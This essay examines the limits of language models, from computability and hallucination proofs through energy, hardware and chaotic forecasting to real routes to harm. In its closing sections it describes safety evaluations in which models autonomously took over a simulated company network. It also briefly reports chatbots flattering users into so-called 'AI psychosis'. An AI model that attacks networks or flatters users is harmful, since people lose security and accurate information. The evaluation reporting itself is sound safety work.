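A language model can in principle carry out any computation if there is no limit on the length of its chain. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, demonstrated this for an existing model, Meta's Llama 4. They used a Lag system, an old and very simple kind of computer. At each step it reads the first two symbols of a string, adds one or two symbols to the end according to a rule, and deletes the first symbol. If the rule for "ab" is to add "c", the string "abba" becomes "bbac".

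One Lag system, with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules, can simulate any Turing machine. The researchers found instructions that made Llama 4 apply all 1,857 rules correctly. Checking this finite set of rules is enough to show that Llama 4 can run the system, because each step depends only on the two symbols being read. A simple loop gives the model the next two symbols at each step.

The result assumes that the string serving as memory can grow without limit and that the model always gives the same output for the same input. The first assumption is an idealisation, as it is for every real computer. Developers can meet the second by switching off the random choice of tokens. Real models also have a fixed context window, the amount of text they can take in at once. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives 256,000 tokens as an example. Lewandowski and colleagues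 get around this limit by keeping the string outside the window and showing the model only a small part of it.

Lewandowski and colleagues also made untrained models with random weights universal, after training a separate pair of networks to translate the symbols into a suitable code. Universality is a very weak sign of ability, since a model that produces only gibberish can have it. They conclude that when a language model fails at a computable task, the cause is the prompt and not an inherent limit. This is true in principle, but it would not help a user if the prompt had to be a million pages long or the computation took a billion years.

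The universality result refutes the claim that language models as a class cannot carry out some computations that ordinary computers can. It is consistent with the limit on a single pass, because the loop supplies the extra steps.

### Tasks that need more work than one pass supplies

In *Hallucination Stations*, Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka (2025) derive a limit from the total computation in a pass. Attention compares every token with every other, so the computation for *n* tokens grows roughly as *n*². They argue that a language model cannot reliably carry out a task that needs more computation than this, or check whether someone else has done so correctly. They conclude that AI agents, which use language models to act on their own, will fail at sufficiently complex tasks.

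The argument is sound for a model that has to answer in a single pass, but one of its examples, multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices, is badly chosen. The usual method takes about *n*³ multiplications, or a million for *n* = 100. The two matrices together contain 20,000 numbers, and a pass that compares each of these with every other performs 400 million operations. A pass therefore has more than enough computation, although a trained model may still get the product wrong.

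A chain of thought increases the total number of comparisons a model makes. Suppose a task needs a billion comparisons and its input has 1,000 tokens, so the first pass makes about a million. Each new token adds a comparison with every token before it, so the total reaches a billion after about 44,000 more tokens, which current models can write. The extra work is useful only if the task divides into suitable steps, but any program already consists of small steps.

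Sikka and Sikka reply that each step of a reasoning model has the same limit as before, and that models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks. The first reply is weak, because a Turing machine does almost nothing in one step and can still compute whatever any computer can. The second is correct for some tasks, such as listing all 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips through twenty cities. But people couldn't list them either, and Concorde finds the shortest trip without doing so. A model can also write a short program and leave most of the work to an ordinary computer that runs it. Sikka and Sikka accept that developers can build more capable systems around a language model, so their result is best read as a warning against using the model alone.

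### Apple's puzzle experiments

Sikka and Sikka cite an experiment at Apple to support their view. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made harder in small steps, and used a simulator to check every move. They compared models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with versions that answered without a long chain of thought, and ran each puzzle 25 times at each size.

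In the best-known puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player has to move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another. Only one disc may move at a time, and a larger disc may never lie on a smaller one. Before the largest disc can move, the other *n* − 1 discs have to be on the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move again to end up on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the smallest possible number of moves for *n* discs, then

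$$M(n)=2M(n-1)+1=2^n-1$$

Three discs take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

The versions without long chains did as well as or better than the reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds failed completely on large ones. Near the size at which they failed, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

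Critics objected that the experiment had partly measured how much the models could write. Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the models had to list every move and sometimes said that they were stopping to save space. Apple's limit was 64,000 tokens. If a move takes about ten tokens, a thirteen-disc solution needs about 82,000, which is over the limit. But a ten-disc solution needs only about 10,000, and the models were already failing at that size, so the limit explains only part of the result.

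Errors also compound, as in the 100-step plan discussed earlier. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, completes 1,023 moves without an error only 36% of the time. At 99% per move, it would almost never do so. A small, steady error rate can therefore make the final score collapse, even if no single move is difficult. The models' shorter chains are harder to explain this way and suggest that the models had also stopped working through the puzzle.

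Lawsen found that several models could write a short program that prints the solution for fifteen discs. This avoids the length limit, but the program is in many textbooks, so a model could have memorised it. He also noted that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no model could have solved them.

Later tests confirmed parts of both positions. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so they did not have to write the whole solution at once. The models still had trouble at around eight discs. When the researchers limited the river-crossing tests to solvable puzzles, the models solved very large ones.

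Meyerson and colleagues went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, solve the puzzle with twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model chose a single move, and the system repeated the call until one answer was a set number of votes ahead. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, which has probability *p*, the chance that the wrong answer is first to lead by three votes is

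$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^3}$$

For *p* = 0.999 this is about one in a billion, so the chance of any error in a million moves is about 0.1%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and voting would not help with a move that the model usually gets wrong. The researchers also told the model which strategy to use, so their result shows that a language model can be part of a system that reliably carries out a known method for a very long time, but not that the model would have discovered the method.

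Apple's experiment is still good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable on long tasks when they worked alone. It does not support a computational limit at ten discs, because each move is simple and a chain long enough to list every move fits within the models' budget.

### Why every model must be wrong about something

Other theorems are about hallucination, where a language model presents false statements as fact. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination Is Inevitable*, claimed to prove that no language model can avoid it. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, credit them with the first such proof, and Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, present a similar one.

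The proof begins with a list of all the models under consideration and a list of questions, for example three models and three yes-or-no questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 answers | yes | no | no |
| Model 2 answers | yes | yes | no |
| Model 3 answers | no | yes | no |
| Answer defined as true | no | no | yes |

The last row reverses the answers on the diagonal, which are Model 1's answer to Question 1, Model 2's to Question 2 and Model 3's to Question 3. Each model is therefore wrong at least once. The same construction works for an infinite list, so adding larger or better-trained models to the list doesn't prevent these errors.

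This argument is valid, but it defines the true answers so that they contradict the models' outputs. In the table, the answer to Question 1 is "no" only because Model 1 outputs "yes". Real questions, such as what the capital of France is, have answers that don't depend on any model's output. The theorem establishes that for some pattern of answers, every model on the list would get something wrong, but not that the facts of our world form such a pattern. A program that isn't on the list could even give all the "true" answers, because the proof shows how to compute them.

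Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model must be wrong on infinitely many inputs, but their printed proof contains a slip. It assigns question *k* to model "*k* mod (*k* + 1)", the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1. This is always *k*, so the proof guarantees only one error for each model. An easy repair is to go through the models in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that each one comes up infinitely often.

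Mohsin and colleagues' strongest result uses the halting problem instead of the artificial truth. If a model answered "stops" or "runs forever" for every program and was wrong about only finitely many, someone could store the correct answers for those programs in a table and use the model for the rest. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs. The researchers say this matters in practice because users ask whether a loop in their code will end. Many such loops are easy to judge, however, and the theorem doesn't show how often a model will get them wrong.

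Memory also limits language models, because a finite number of parameters cannot store an unlimited number of facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Shi and colleagues give the example of reciting the third paragraph on page 78 of *1984*. They argue that a model can escape such limits by looking things up, but they treat the source as an oracle that always gives the right answer. Real search engines and databases contain errors, so looking things up reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it.

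### Models that can say "I don't know"

The proofs count any answer other than the defined truth as an error, even "I don't know", and the halting version allows only two answers. Adam Kalai and three colleagues (2025) reply in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model can avoid hallucination by abstaining. They describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else.

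Such a system is also not very useful, and Kalai and his colleagues don't claim that it is easy to make a language model both accurate and helpful. Their mathematics suggests that a model will make mistakes about rare facts after its initial training on text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The question is why later training doesn't teach models to admit ignorance more often.

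They blame the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model whose answer has a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so it should always guess. Mohsin and colleagues make the same criticism of existing tests, although they consider hallucination inevitable.

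Kalai and his colleagues propose telling the model how confident it has to be and subtracting points for errors. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for answering. This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6.

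OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, published an example of how abstaining can reduce errors. On a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and almost never abstained. A version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and only 26% incorrectly, because it declined to answer the other 52%. The older model would rank higher on a test that counts only right answers.

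Abstaining works only if a model can detect when it is likely to be wrong. It also leaves a user who needs an answer without one. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that an accurate, trusted system must leave some tasks unsolved even if it is allowed to say "I don't know". Kalai's reply therefore answers the claim that a model must make false statements, but not the claim that it must fail to answer some questions.

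### Some errors and frequent errors

A model can make infinitely many mistakes and still be wrong very rarely. Suppose a program is wrong about 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and right about all other numbers. It makes infinitely many mistakes, but only nine of them are among the first billion numbers. Shi and colleagues say that their result concerns the worst case and doesn't depend on how often each question comes up.

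A user needs to know how often the model is wrong on the questions people ask it, and how much damage the errors do. If a medical chatbot answers a million questions a year and gives dangerous advice in 0.1% of cases, it gives 1,000 dangerous answers a year. The hallucination theorems would still hold if that rate were a thousand times higher or lower. They rule out a guarantee that a model which always answers will be right about everything, but they are no reason to expect that it will make too many mistakes to be useful, or too many to carry out a harmful plan.

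The diagonal argument applies equally to a list of experts, so people are subject to the same limit. Hospitals and airlines use checklists, second opinions and automatic alarms to catch staff errors before they cause harm. Such checks can also make an AI system more reliable, including one that someone uses to do damage.

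## Energy, hardware and unpredictable events

The theorems so far cover how many steps a program takes and how much memory it uses, but not what these cost. The cost of electricity and chips already slows AI developers down.

### The least energy that erasing a bit can take

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the smallest amount of heat that a computer must give off when it erases one bit. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. Afterwards the memory has half as many possible states, and by the second law of thermodynamics the lost disorder has to reappear elsewhere, as heat. The minimum is

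$$E = k_B\,T \ln 2$$

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k*_B, Boltzmann's constant, is about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature (about 300 kelvins) this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Nvidia's B200, a common AI chip, draws about 1,000 watts and can do roughly 2.2 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Each operation therefore takes about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 160 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. This ratio overstates the room for improvement, because an arithmetic operation erases many bits. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and keeping only a 16-bit answer turns 32 bits into 16, so it erases at least 16. That alone reduces the ratio to about 10 million.

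Real circuits also erase bits along the way. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the output doesn't show which. In the most pessimistic case, each of the B200's 208 billion transistors would erase a bit in every clock cycle, about two billion times a second. The chip would then be using only about 800 times the minimum energy. The true multiple is between 800 and 10 million.

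*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) made the same pessimistic assumption about an Intel processor of its time and found that it was about a factor of a thousand from Landauer's limit. From 1946 to 2009, the efficiency of processors doubled every 1.57 years, a pace that would close a thousandfold gap in about 16 years. The paper therefore projected that the trend would reach the limit within 15 to 60 years.

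It also describes a way around the limit by never erasing information. For example, a gate can take two bits and output the first bit, plus a second bit that shows whether the two inputs differ. This loses no information, because the inputs can be worked out from the outputs. Known physics sets no minimum energy for computations made entirely of such reversible steps. Nobody has yet built a processor on this principle that competes with ordinary ones.

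Engineers will probably meet other obstacles before Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), an operation on 16-bit numbers takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading one bit from a computer's main memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. Since Landauer's limit is about erasing bits, it hardly affects the energy needed to fetch them.

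The limit also applies to brains, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts. The physics of energy therefore gives no reason to think that machines can't reach human-level intelligence, though today's chips may be a very wasteful way to do it.

### Power, chips, memory and money

The limits that matter now are far above the physical minimum. A data centre with a gigawatt of power, the output of a large nuclear reactor, could run 500,000 B200s if each needs 2 kilowatts including cooling and networking. At $35,000 each, within the range Nvidia's chief executive gave at the launch, the chips alone would cost $17.5 billion. Working at 40% of their top speed, they would do about 4.4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, so this site could repeat that training in about 13 hours.

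Memory is a separate bottleneck. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored in one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A B200 chip holds about 190 gigabytes, so the model needs at least six chips. The chips have to read all the numbers from memory to produce a token, which takes about 21 milliseconds at 8,000 gigabytes a second per chip. The arithmetic takes only about 0.15 milliseconds, so the chips are idle most of the time. Developers reduce this idle time by serving many users each time the chips read the numbers, and by designing models that use only some of their numbers for each token. Faster arithmetic still helps little without faster memory. Three companies make most of the type of memory that AI chips need.

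Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that training runs 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip supply as the tightest limits. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and it expected the total to more than double by 2030. The 2024 figure was 1.5% of the world's consumption, or as much as 47 one-gigawatt sites would use running nonstop. The world has enough electricity for this, but a single site may wait years for a grid connection, transformers or gas turbines.

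Better methods partly make up for such limits. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing needed to predict text at a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Five more years at that rate would cut the computing needed by a factor of about 180. The trend may not last, and developers could run short of suitable training text as well as chips.

Cost also restricts training much more than use. The gigawatt site costs billions of dollars, but anyone who obtains a finished trillion-parameter model can run a copy on six or eight chips for a few hundred thousand dollars.

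### How errors grow in a chaotic system

More computing power does not always produce better predictions. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so two nearly identical starts soon lead to very different outcomes.

Suppose a weather forecast starts with an error of a quarter of a degree, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once it is off by 8 degrees. The error has to double five times to get there, which takes ten days. If meteorologists then measure the starting state a thousand times more precisely, they gain

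$$2\text{ days}\times\log_2 1000\approx 20\text{ days}$$

Measuring a million times more precisely extends a useful forecast by 40 days. Forecasting usefully 90 days ahead would require measurements about a trillion times more precise than the original ones.

The real atmosphere may be even less predictable. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz pointed out that errors grow faster in small eddies than in large weather systems, and then spread from the eddies to the larger systems. Measuring finer detail therefore brings diminishing gains. By a common estimate, each time meteorologists halve the size of the smallest eddies they can measure, they extend the forecast by only about 0.63 times as much as the previous halving did. If the first halving adds a day, the next two add 0.63 and 0.40 days, and all the halvings together add at most 1/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 days. Under these assumptions, no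 instruments, however good, can extend the forecast beyond a certain limit.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, use chaos to argue that some tasks have a low ceiling for any intelligence. They put the useful range of weather simulations at about ten days, after which historical averages for the same place are a better guide. Better instruments and more accurate equations can reduce some of the initial uncertainty, but nobody can remove the part that comes from quantum effects. They acknowledge that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when single events are not. Anyone can predict that January in Norway will be colder than July, even though nobody can forecast the dates of next year's storms. In other systems, the statistics also change unpredictably.

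AI has improved forecasts within this range. Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in 2024 and trained on about 40 years of weather records, produces a 15-day forecast in minutes. In its developers' tests, it beat the leading European system on 97% of the measures they compared. But such models are a poor guide to where the limit lies. In 2023 the meteorologists Tobias Selz and George Craig found that very small starting errors grew far too slowly in one of them, which, taken literally, would mean that the weather has no limit of predictability.

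### Chaos in brains

Heninger and Johnson also apply their argument to people. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, although it isn't clear whether whole brains do. If atomic-scale noise in a brain can grow enough to change a person's decisions, even a superintelligence could not predict everything that person will do, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder. Building AI by copying a brain would also be harder, since the copy might need to include individual proteins or even atoms.

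A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argues that the second point has little bearing on building AI. In the commenter's view, everything useful that a brain does has a reason that people could in principle write into a program. Chaos has no dependable effects beyond those of randomness, so a program could use a random-number generator instead. The commenter accepts that chaos makes it impossible to forecast a person's exact thoughts days ahead, but doubts that anyone should have expected to do so.

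Another reply in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* is that a capable system would choose a plan that doesn't depend on unpredictable events. A sailor, for instance, can cross an ocean without a forecast for every day by checking the wind and adjusting the sails. This works only when the plan leaves time to notice changes and respond. An investor who has to decide today whether to fund a factory that will open in ten years can't adjust nearly as easily.

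### How predictable are elections and wars?

Human affairs are chaotic, and they also depend on decisions that people have not yet made. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the American presidency, by 537 votes. No forecaster could have known that result a month earlier, because almost anything might have changed it.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that chess is unusual because the speed of human thought limits players. They think most of the remaining error in forecasting is "irreducible" because it comes from chance in the events themselves, and that people are already close to the minimum. They admit that their prediction is somewhat vague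 because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as overconfidence.

A common measure, the Brier score, shows what irreducible error is. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. A forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of

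$$0.7\times(0.7-1)^2+0.3\times(0.7-0)^2=0.21$$

No forecaster can expect a better score on this question. Someone who says 60% can expect a score of 0.22, which is only slightly worse. Luck changes the score on each question by much more than this difference, so it would take about 340 independent questions of this kind to tell the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence. Most contests between people and AI have used fewer questions.

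### Forecasting contests in 2026

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a seasonal contest run by the forecasting website Metaculus. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who made the winning program, says it took him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions cover only about four months.

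Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots, answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores below. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals | Statistically clear human lead? |
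|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Professional forecasters' lead over bots had nearly vanished by 2026, but the test is not precise enough to show which is better. In spring, for example, the professionals answered only 99 questions, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. In summer, four of the ten professionals each still beat every bot. It is also unclear how much of the professionals' score reflects their own judgment, because professional forecasters use language models too, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

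The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July, using the institute's own test. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The institute last collected their forecasts in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and it warns that this estimate becomes less reliable over time.

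Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a financial interest in how they compare with AI, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, which usually beat individuals, and update more often. The company also suspects that some AI systems copied their forecasts from prediction markets, where people bet on events. On questions taken from these markets, GPT-4.5 had access to the market price, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with that price.

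In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had improved on the market prices they were given. After allowing for the chance that some would do well by luck, Dominus found none who clearly had, though the superforecasters' median forecast and the best AI system both came close. This fits the view that little predictable information remains once a market has set its price, but a small improvement would be hard to detect with so few questions.

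### Is there room above the best people?

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since none of these contests shows AI clearly ahead of the best human teams. But the results don't establish their explanation, that people are close to the limit. If that is right, AI should level off at about the human score; otherwise, it should pass people and keep improving. A tie in 2026 fits both possibilities, because AI would match the human score when it caught up in either case.

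Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study that supports the first theory. In it, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football and 6% on films' box-office takings. The essay argues that football is a poor guide to politics because sports leagues try to keep matches even, with salary caps and rules that give weak teams the first choice of new players. The football markets' Brier score was about 0.04 better than the score from always guessing 50%, while Metaculus professionals do 0.13 better than that baseline, mostly on geopolitical questions.

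The essay makes three rough guesses at how well the best possible AI might forecast, one of them based on how far chess programs have surpassed people. The guesses imply that if a good prediction market gave a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen, such an AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%. The essay gives a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the top human forecasters, but by these guesses much of the future would still be uncertain even then.

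Forecasts for years ahead are still almost untested, because capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough. Questions about the effects of a decision, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget, are also almost untested. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tried AI systems on "what if" questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts it consulted expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the top superforecasters on these questions. Such questions matter more to planners than those in most forecasting contests, because a planner has to compare what would follow from each option.

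## What a system needs in order to cause harm

People often do damage they did not foresee, and a machine that forecasts badly can do the same. The last of the six questions for any theorem is whether the outcome at issue requires solving the problem the theorem covers. Harm often doesn't, because it can come about in many ways and only one has to work. A proof that no program can handle every case of a problem therefore doesn't rule out harm, since a program may need to handle only one case to cause it.

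Suppose a company's network has 20 possible ways in, and each works for an attacker 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If a mathematical limit closes ten of them, the chance is still 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The limit protects the company fully only if every way in depends on the step the limit rules out.

### Harm from a simple division

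Australia's Robodebt scheme did great harm without any intelligence. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to reclaim what it believed were welfare overpayments. The law based benefits on a person's actual income each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave only a total for the year or for a period stated by an employer. The program divided this total evenly among the fortnights. If a person had received more benefit in a fortnight than this average income allowed, the program treated the excess as a debt.

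Take a student who earns $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, or $13,000 in all. She then stops working, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she has no income. If the record covers the whole year, the program calculates

$$\frac{\$13{,}000}{26\text{ fortnights}}=\$500\text{ per fortnight}$$

and assumes that she earned $500 in every fortnight, including those without work. Suppose that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $150. The program then finds an overpayment of 0.5 × (500 − 150) = $175 in each of the 13 fortnights, or $2,275 in total. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to $2,502.50. In fact she owes nothing.

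An expert who reported to the public inquiry explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that few people without standard full-time jobs have earnings as steady as income averaging assumes. Students were particularly exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how this error reached so many people. Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year by hand, and contacted employers when necessary. From September 2016, the new system sent 20,000 notices a week. Recipients had to disprove the figures themselves, sometimes for work from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In the trial runs, only about 40% of recipients had made contact. By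 late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had dealt with, had debts based on averaged income.

The inquiry called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government eventually refunded 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that the scheme was linked to several suicides, and that a further settlement of $475 million was reached in September 2025. The scheme also lost money. In *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the minister Bill Shorten read from the inquiry's report and put the total cost at about $971 million and the net cost at $565 million.

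The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) partly supports the view that people, not the program, were to blame. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department while the government was preparing the scheme and the other by misleading the ombudsman who was investigating it. It cleared four other people of corruption. But officials could not have sent out 20,000 notices a week by hand. The program made that speed possible once people had given it access to tax records and the authority to demand money. A more intelligent program with the same access might have done less harm, for example by allowing for the many people who don't work all year.

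The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to get them reviewed, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules behind those decisions. It also suggested a public body to audit such systems. These safeguards make sense however sophisticated the program is.

### Breaking into computer networks

Cyberattacks require far more skill than division, and tests of this skill are more advanced than tests for most other kinds of harm. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes April 2026 tests of a model from the AI company Anthropic. The institute had built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. It estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete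 them.

The model could use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt. It took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the network in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That version also completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the 32-step network in three of ten.

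Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. Two versions that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons.

Compounding errors can ruin long plans, but they protect against harm less than one might expect, because a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. Suppose a plan has 32 equally hard steps and one failure ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attempts, since 0.963³² ≈ 0.30. At 98.4% per step, it would finish 60%. This is only a rough illustration, since real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often try again.

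The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. The AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack. No staff were watching for intruders, the usual defensive software was missing, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has access, but can't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

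The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, the estimated doubling time was eight months. The change raised the implied yearly growth from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. The institute says it is unclear whether a new, faster trend has begun.

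Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw in software from developing a way to exploit it, and an attacker needs both skills. On an index of about 15 tests, most of which measure exploit development, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. Anthropic gave selected companies early access to the model so that they could secure their software. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded for 21 major organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic was paying for up to $100 million worth of use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The findings sent to the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, contained one minor flaw and four false alarms. The lead maintainer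 saw no sign that the model did better than the tools they already had.

No program can find every flaw in every piece of software, because anyone who had such a program could use it to solve the halting problem, which is undecidable. This limit does little to protect defenders, since an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw. Defenders would like to find every flaw, but they don't need to. They can run the same models on their own code first and fix the flaws that attackers are likely to find.

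### Changing people's minds

An attacker who can't get into a system may be able to talk someone into opening it, so skill at persuasion matters for many kinds of harm. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than changed survey answers would be, because donors have to give something up.

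A persuader doesn't have to predict what any particular person will do, so chaos in the brain, if it exists, may not prevent persuasion. Suppose one person in 50 gives money after reading an ordinary message, and one in 20 after reading a better one. A sender who reaches a million people gains 30,000 donors by using the better message, without knowing who they will be. A program can also hold thousands of conversations at once, which no canvasser can do.

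The experiment does not measure harm. Participants in a study have agreed to take part, while a swindler first has to get strangers to pay attention. Giving to a good cause is also very different from handing over one's savings. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the widely expected risk of AI being used to manipulate elections had not materialised as of 2025. Other effects surprised most observers. Without anyone planning a campaign of persuasion, some chatbots agreed with their users so readily that people began to speak of "AI psychosis".

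### Practical work in a laboratory

The gap between advice and results is easiest to see in biology. An AI system may give good advice, but someone still has to do the work by hand, and written instructions leave out much of what an experienced worker does.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices. One group could use language models from mid-2025, while the other had the internet but no language models. The main measure was how many people completed a whole series of laboratory tasks. In the group with language models, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the groups were almost equal in size, these percentages correspond to four people and five.

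The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. If the models had really doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about 28% of the time. So many people failed in both groups that a moderate effect would have been easy to miss.

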